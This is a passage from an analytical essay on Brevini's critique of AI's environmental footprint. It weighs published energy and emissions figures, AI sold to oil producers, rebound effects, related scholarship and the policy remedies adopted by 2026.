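- The carbon figure subtracts the clean energy that Google buys. In 2024 the electricity grids that supplied its data centres emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour on average, but Google counts 94. With the grid figure, the median prompt would cause about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much.

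Other companies' figures are hard to compare with Google's. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT request uses 0.34 watt-hours, without saying how OpenAI measured it. The French company Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent and 45 millilitres of water for a 400-token response (roughly 300 words), based on an assessment of the model's whole life cycle. The figures differ partly because each company counted different things.

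The electricity figures are far below the 3 watt-hours that many newspapers give for a ChatGPT request. Luccioni and colleagues traced that number to a 2023 remark by the chairman of Google's parent company, who said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a web search. Somebody then multiplied Google's 2009 figure for the electricity used by a search by ten. Luccioni and colleagues found the result repeated in 53 of the 100 articles they examined.

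Such numbers stay in use because little has been published to replace them. In 2022, the best year for openness, developers released energy or emissions data for 10% of notable new models. Luccioni and colleagues also looked at traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. They found that in May 2025, 84% of use was of models whose developers had released no data that outsiders could use to estimate environmental impact. This lack of disclosure is the strongest support in the later evidence for Brevini's complaint that AI's environmental impact is hidden, and it fits the title of her 2020 article better than any of the figures she quotes.

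### Disposal, and AI for oil companies

The 2024 article has no figures for electronic waste. According to a UN report Brevini cites in the 2026 article, the world threw away a record 62 million tonnes of it in 2022, 82% more than in 2010. That total covers anything with a plug or a battery, including fridges and toys, and she gives no separate figure for AI servers. She writes that new AI chips are causing "unprecedented levels of electronic waste", but her source is an opinion piece in the trade press. Companies probably replace servers faster when better chips come out each year, which would make her worry reasonable, but the UN total doesn't show how much waste this causes.

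The 2024 article ends its list of environmental harms with the AI that technology companies sell to oil and gas producers. Brevini quotes a forecast by Zion Market Research that this market would grow from $1.75 billion in 2018 to $4.01 billion in 2025, and names Exxon Mobil, Shell and Petrobras as customers. A sales forecast doesn't measure how much extra oil was extracted, but the emissions from that oil could still be large compared with AI's own. Burning a barrel of oil releases a little over 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so about 21,000 barrels would match the emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B, and a big oil field produces that much in a few hours. None of the energy figures above would include these emissions, and Brevini is right to ask about them.

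### Growth since 2020

When *Black boxes, not green* appeared, the electricity use of data centres had been almost flat for years. Computing capacity grew by 550% between 2010 and 2018, but electricity use rose by only 6% because the machines became much more efficient. In 2021 Patterson and colleagues wrote that the "long-feared explosion of datacenter energy usage has not materialized". In 2022 Patterson and several of the same colleagues published a forecast titled *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*. At that time, applying the five-cars figure to ordinary models, or the 14% projection to AI, overstated AI's footprint many times over.

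Data centres' electricity use has since grown, roughly doubling between 2018 and 2024. According to a report by the UN's telecommunications agency, quoted by the news site IT-Online, four leading AI companies' emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy have risen by 150% on average since 2020. In the IEA's scenario for 2030, American data centres use more electricity than the country's production of steel, aluminium, cement, chemicals and all other energy-intensive goods combined.

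Efficiency has continued to improve, but no longer enough to keep total electricity use flat. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy for a median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, yet Google's total electricity use grew from 2023 to 2024. The old figures were wrong for the systems they described, and later growth doesn't make them correct. But because of that growth, a critic writing now could make a stronger case than Brevini had in 2020 by replacing the 284 tonnes and the 14% with the IEA's totals and the developers' own reports.

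## The article's place in research on AI and climate

Media scholars were writing about the energy use and waste of digital equipment well before *Black boxes, not green*. Brevini names Richard Maxwell and Toby Miller's *Greening the Media* (2012) as the pioneering work. They treated media technology as physical equipment and followed its environmental harm through to disposal.

Brevini and Graham Murdock addressed climate in *Carbon Capitalism and Communication* (2017), a collection that includes a chapter by Vincent Mosco on cloud computing. Mosco pointed out that storing files in the cloud instead of on a flash drive requires a server farm, which needs electricity to run and water for cooling. Brevini and Murdock write in the book that new digital systems "place escalating demands on energy, water and resources" and add to the waste from devices that people discard ever sooner. In the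 2024 article, Brevini uses nearly the same sentence with AI as its subject. Her account of AI's environmental impact applies an existing argument about digital technology in general, which helps explain why so many of her figures cover all of ICT.

Others made parts of Brevini's 2020 argument before she did. In 2018 Kate Crawford, who studies AI's social effects, and the artist Vladan Joler mapped what goes into a single Amazon Echo speaker, from mining to electronic waste. That year the French journalist Guillaume Pitron published a book on rare metals, which Ribeiro Mendes summarises in *The Environmental Toll of Digital Technologies* (2024). Pitron claimed that digital technology was making the climate crisis worse and that its promoters hid this, partly by calling their products "green" and partly by leaving the actual harm out of company and government reports. In 2019 Strubell and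 colleagues estimated the emissions from training language models.

Brevini's contribution in 2020 was to connect these material costs to a critique of AI as a myth, and to present both to scholars who thought of algorithms mainly as a problem of information. A 2019 literature review by Kuntsman and Rattle, which Brevini cites, had found that even researchers who studied digital technology and sustainability together overlooked some of the technology's own harms.

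### Crawford and van Wynsberghe

Seven months after Brevini's article, van Wynsberghe (2021), an ethicist at the University of Bonn, drew a distinction in *Sustainable AI* that many later researchers have used. She separates "AI for sustainability", the use of AI on environmental and social problems, from "the sustainability of AI", which concerns the environmental harm from developing and running AI. She argues that nobody should discuss the first without the second. Her argument is close to Brevini's, but it doesn't include the theory of myth or the criticism of capitalism.

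Van Wynsberghe doesn't cite Brevini and comes to the subject through AI ethics. She thinks ethicists first worried about robot uprisings and superintelligence, then about bias, surveillance and unexplainable algorithms, and should now turn to the environment. She also asks whether a particular task is worth its emissions, a question Brevini's four-step argument leaves out. She wants public and private institutions to use a "proportionality framework" to decide this. She also wants companies to use software that predicts the emissions from training a model, so that they can stop if the total will be too high.

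Her main example is weaker than the idea. She would forbid employers to "tune" a large language model for recruitment, because she reads Strubell and colleagues as showing that adapting a model takes more computing than training it. The heavy computing they measured came from the repeated experiments that go into designing a model. Adapting a finished one normally takes far less. She also uses the five-cars figure, so she and Brevini partly rely on the same overestimate.

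Crawford's *Atlas of AI* (2021) has a broader scope than either. As Ribeiro Mendes explains, Crawford describes AI as an industry that extracts minerals, cheap labour from around the world and data from daily life, while hiding the costs. Brevini starts from what people say about AI and asks what they leave out, whereas Crawford starts from the supply chain. Ribeiro Mendes groups the two with Pitron as critics of deliberately created ignorance, but also asks whether some of the secrecy comes from weak regulation and incurious consumers. The same doubt applies to Brevini's word "artfully", which implies that the concealment is deliberate.

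### From the 2021 book to an "eco-political economy of AI"

Brevini expanded the argument in a short book, *Is AI Good for the Planet?* (2021). According to Eike Petersen's *Book review* in the innovation journal *Prometheus*, she argues that AI harms the planet mainly by using energy and materials directly and by encouraging "uber-consumerism", because it makes production cheaper and marketing more effective. The claim about consumerism is much bolder than anything in the abstract of the 2020 article. In a handbook chapter, *Myths, techno solutionism and artificial intelligence* (2023), Brevini set out a programme of research on AI's material basis.

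By 2026 she had a name for this programme, the "eco-political economy of AI". At each of the three stages of the supply chain (mining, making and running models, and disposal), researchers should ask who holds power as well as how much damage occurs. For this, Brevini borrows four processes from Benjamin Sovacool's work on who loses from climate policy:

- Enclosure, when private owners take over public resources or authority.
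- Exclusion, when planners keep the people affected out of decisions.
- Encroachment, when a project damages ecosystems or merely moves emissions elsewhere.
- Entrenchment, when it makes existing inequality worse.

She says that nobody has yet applied this scheme directly to AI, and she doesn't do so herself. The scheme could still change how a data centre is judged. One that runs entirely on solar power would do well in a carbon count, but it would fail on enclosure and exclusion if the company had bought up a town's water rights in a closed deal.

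Brevini also wants researchers to draw on environmental justice, which asks who bears environmental harm and who gets a say, and on Indigenous knowledge. She mentions seed revival, control of territory and the restoration of mined land in Western Australia. Her reasons for turning to Indigenous communities are good. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* (Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford, 2025) cites a study that found 54% of the materials critical to technology on Indigenous or peasant land, and 62% in areas prone to drought. But Brevini doesn't show how Indigenous knowledge would change an assessment of AI, and none of her examples involves AI.

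Hardly anyone has the data the framework needs. Luccioni and colleagues report that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, does not give detailed information about its suppliers or internal processes, so nobody can carry out a full life-cycle assessment of an AI chip. For the last stage, disposal, they do cite an estimate that AI will create an extra 1.2–5 million tonnes of electronic waste by 2030. That is small next to the world total of 62 million tonnes for 2022 alone.

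### Petersen's objections

Petersen praises the book as timely and well placed to start a public debate, and shares many of Brevini's worries, agreeing, for instance, that harvesting drones don't remove the need to move away from intensively farmed monocultures. But Petersen also makes four criticisms that any defender of Brevini has to answer.

The idea that AI drives consumerism is plausible, Petersen writes, but Brevini offers little scientific evidence for it, and the wider literature doesn't seem to have much either. Consumer demand was rising long before AI. A McKinsey report forecast large economic gains from AI but attributed a sizeable part of them to companies taking market share from slower rivals, which need not increase total consumption.

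Petersen also finds that Brevini sometimes attributes the footprint of the whole IT industry to AI. Petersen is right, and Brevini repeated the mistake in later texts, as her use of the 14% projection shows.

The book gives comparatively little space to AI's benefits, such as better batteries, more precise recycling plants and early warning of faults in wind turbines. A five-page article on neglected costs could fairly leave the benefits to other writers, but answering the question in the book's title, whether AI is good for the planet, requires weighing both.

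Petersen's last and most fundamental objection is that toxic waste and planned obsolescence come from an economy that rewards profit over everything else, and would exist without AI. When oil companies use AI, Petersen argues, the problem is that people still extract oil. On this view, the title could just as well be "Is the economy good for the planet?"

Brevini's reply starts from the same premise. In her interview with The Syllabus, she says that a society's structures shape the technology it develops, and that a few very large companies now build AI for profit. On this view, that is the only AI there is to judge, so we can't learn much about what it will do under current incentives from a list of what it could do under better ones. Petersen would agree with much of this, since the review says that AI's net effect depends almost entirely on social and economic incentives. They disagree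 about whether AI is also to blame.

The use of AI in oil production is the strongest example for Brevini's argument. Luccioni and colleagues describe a deal under which Microsoft's AI would help Exxon Mobil produce an extra 50,000 barrels a day in Texas and New Mexico. Burning that extra oil would release more than 7 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, over 800 times the emissions from training Llama 3.1 405B. The net increase would be smaller if other producers pumped less as a result. Petersen is right that the oil is the underlying problem, but some of the added emissions should still be attributed to the AI that helps produce it.

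*Tackling "AI against sustainability"* (Kunkel, Campbell-Verduyn and colleagues, 2026) argues that van Wynsberghe's two categories don't cover cases like this, where the computers may be efficient and the electricity clean, but the harm comes from what the customer does with the AI. It cites an industry analysis suggesting that AI and other digital tools can cut the cost of producing oil and gas by 10–20%, which could lower prices and slow the move to other fuels.

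### Rebound effects

Brevini's reply also implies that more efficient AI won't necessarily use less energy, because companies will use the savings to grow. Economists call this a rebound effect. The classic case is Jevons' paradox, named after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as its steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for the cheaper power.

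Total energy use is the number of requests multiplied by the energy per request. When Google cut the energy for a median Gemini prompt 33-fold, its total for such prompts would have risen only if people sent more than 33 times as many. According to *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025), a direct rebound needs an efficiency gain and elastic demand, meaning that use grows strongly as the cost falls. Most Gemini users pay nothing per prompt, so lower costs probably increase use mainly by letting Google put AI into more products.

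Luccioni and colleagues point out that Nvidia shipped 3.7 million AI processors in 2024, over a million more than in 2023, even though the processors had become more efficient. The increase is consistent with a rebound but doesn't prove one. Demand might have grown almost as fast without the efficiency gains, because ChatGPT had made AI popular and investors were spending heavily on it. To measure the rebound, a researcher would have to estimate how much computing people would have bought at the old cost.

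Reviewers disagree about how strong the evidence is. *Expert Assessment* (2025) lists rebound among the best-supported ways AI harms the environment, while *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026) describes environmental research on AI's systemic effects as limited and mostly conceptual. The second judgment fits the evidence on AI better. Good studies have measured rebound in energy, water and roads, but they can't show how large the effect is for AI. Luccioni and colleagues themselves warn that Jevons' paradox can oversimplify the causes of growth.

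They do no better than Brevini on consumerism. Their main example is targeted advertising, and they report that Amazon's recommendations produce almost a third of its sales. But some of those customers would have bought the same thing, or something else, without the recommendation. The companies treat the data that could settle this as a trade secret, so Petersen's objection still stands.

Rebound effects therefore support only part of Brevini's argument. They show why nobody can predict AI's footprint from its efficiency without also looking at the market. But the same pattern occurs with coal, roads and farming, which supports Petersen's view that the cause lies in the economy. Luccioni and colleagues still give a practical reason to single out AI: governments can treat some of its uses differently from others, for example by favouring climate research over personalised advertising when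 energy is scarce.

### Schütze's rejection of sustainable AI

Schütze's *The Problem of Sustainable AI* draws a more radical conclusion, partly from Brevini's work. It takes the environmental costs from Brevini's 2021 book and the account of AI as an ideology from her chapter of the same year. Schütze argues that using AI for the climate means relying on a destructive economic system to repair itself, and that even well-meant projects keep that system going and draw attention away from political solutions.

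Schütze's main analogy comes from the writer Elizabeth Kolbert. Engineers reversed the flow of the Chicago River, which later gave invasive carp a route to the Great Lakes, so other engineers electrified the river to stop the fish. Schütze sees the same pattern in AI projects that monitor forests, and asks why anyone would monitor a forest that had been healthy all along. But many forests are unhealthy now, regardless of who caused it, and by Schütze's own account the electric barrier has so far kept the carp out of Lake Michigan.

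Schütze grants that AI may provide good solutions for water, energy and transport, but says that these solutions do considerable social and environmental harm. This claim calls for comparing the benefits and harms of each project, which Schütze doesn't do. A small model that finds methane leaks might easily prevent more emissions than it causes. Brevini is less absolute, writing at the end of the 2024 article that society can still choose to develop a "green AI", though she thinks current development shows little sign of it.

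### The remedies and what became of them

Brevini's proposals in the 2024 article are modest for someone who blames capitalism, and Petersen had already called those in the book "almost tame". By late 2026, governments had adopted parts of several:

- Brevini wants governments to require green certification of data centres, with the goal of zero emissions. EU rules now make operators of larger data centres report their energy and water use every year. This is disclosure without a duty to reach zero, and it doesn't separate AI from other computing.
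- She proposes a carbon footprint label for technology, covering raw materials, carbon costs and recycling options. Energy labels have worked for household appliances, and researchers have proposed them for AI models, but Luccioni and colleagues note that no central authority exists to run such a scheme. The energy records that the EU AI Act requires are for regulators, so they fall well short of a public label.
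- She wants manufacturers to make devices last longer and to supply spare parts. Since June 2025 the EU has required this for smartphones and tablets. It is the closest match to her list, but the rules do not cover the servers that run AI.
- She calls for education about green technology and overconsumption. Under the same heading she suggests banning products that need a great deal of data and energy, which is a far stronger measure than education.

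UNESCO's 2021 recommendation against disproportionately harmful AI systems comes closest to that ban, but it isn't binding and sets no threshold. Van Wynsberghe's proportionality framework would supply one if governments could agree on how to weigh a model's usefulness against its emissions.

Kunkel and colleagues point out that the AI Act's transparency rules don't cover environmental harm from the way customers use AI, as in the oil example. They want companies to report these indirect emissions too. Industry has mostly offered voluntary measures. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, a group of countries and 37 companies formed a Coalition for Sustainable AI to develop standards for measuring energy use. But Tech Policy Press' *Jevons Paradox Makes Regulating AI Sustainability Imperative* describes the AI community as stuck at voluntary commitments.

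None of Brevini's four main remedies would limit total growth. Companies can keep building new data centres even if each one is certified, and a label can make each product greener while people buy more of them. Luccioni and colleagues note that policies which raise the price of resources have limited some rebound effects in the past, and they mention a carbon tax on data centres as an idea that is still marginal in the field. Such a tax would also fit Petersen's position, because it changes incentives without requiring anyone to decide how much of the blame belongs to AI.
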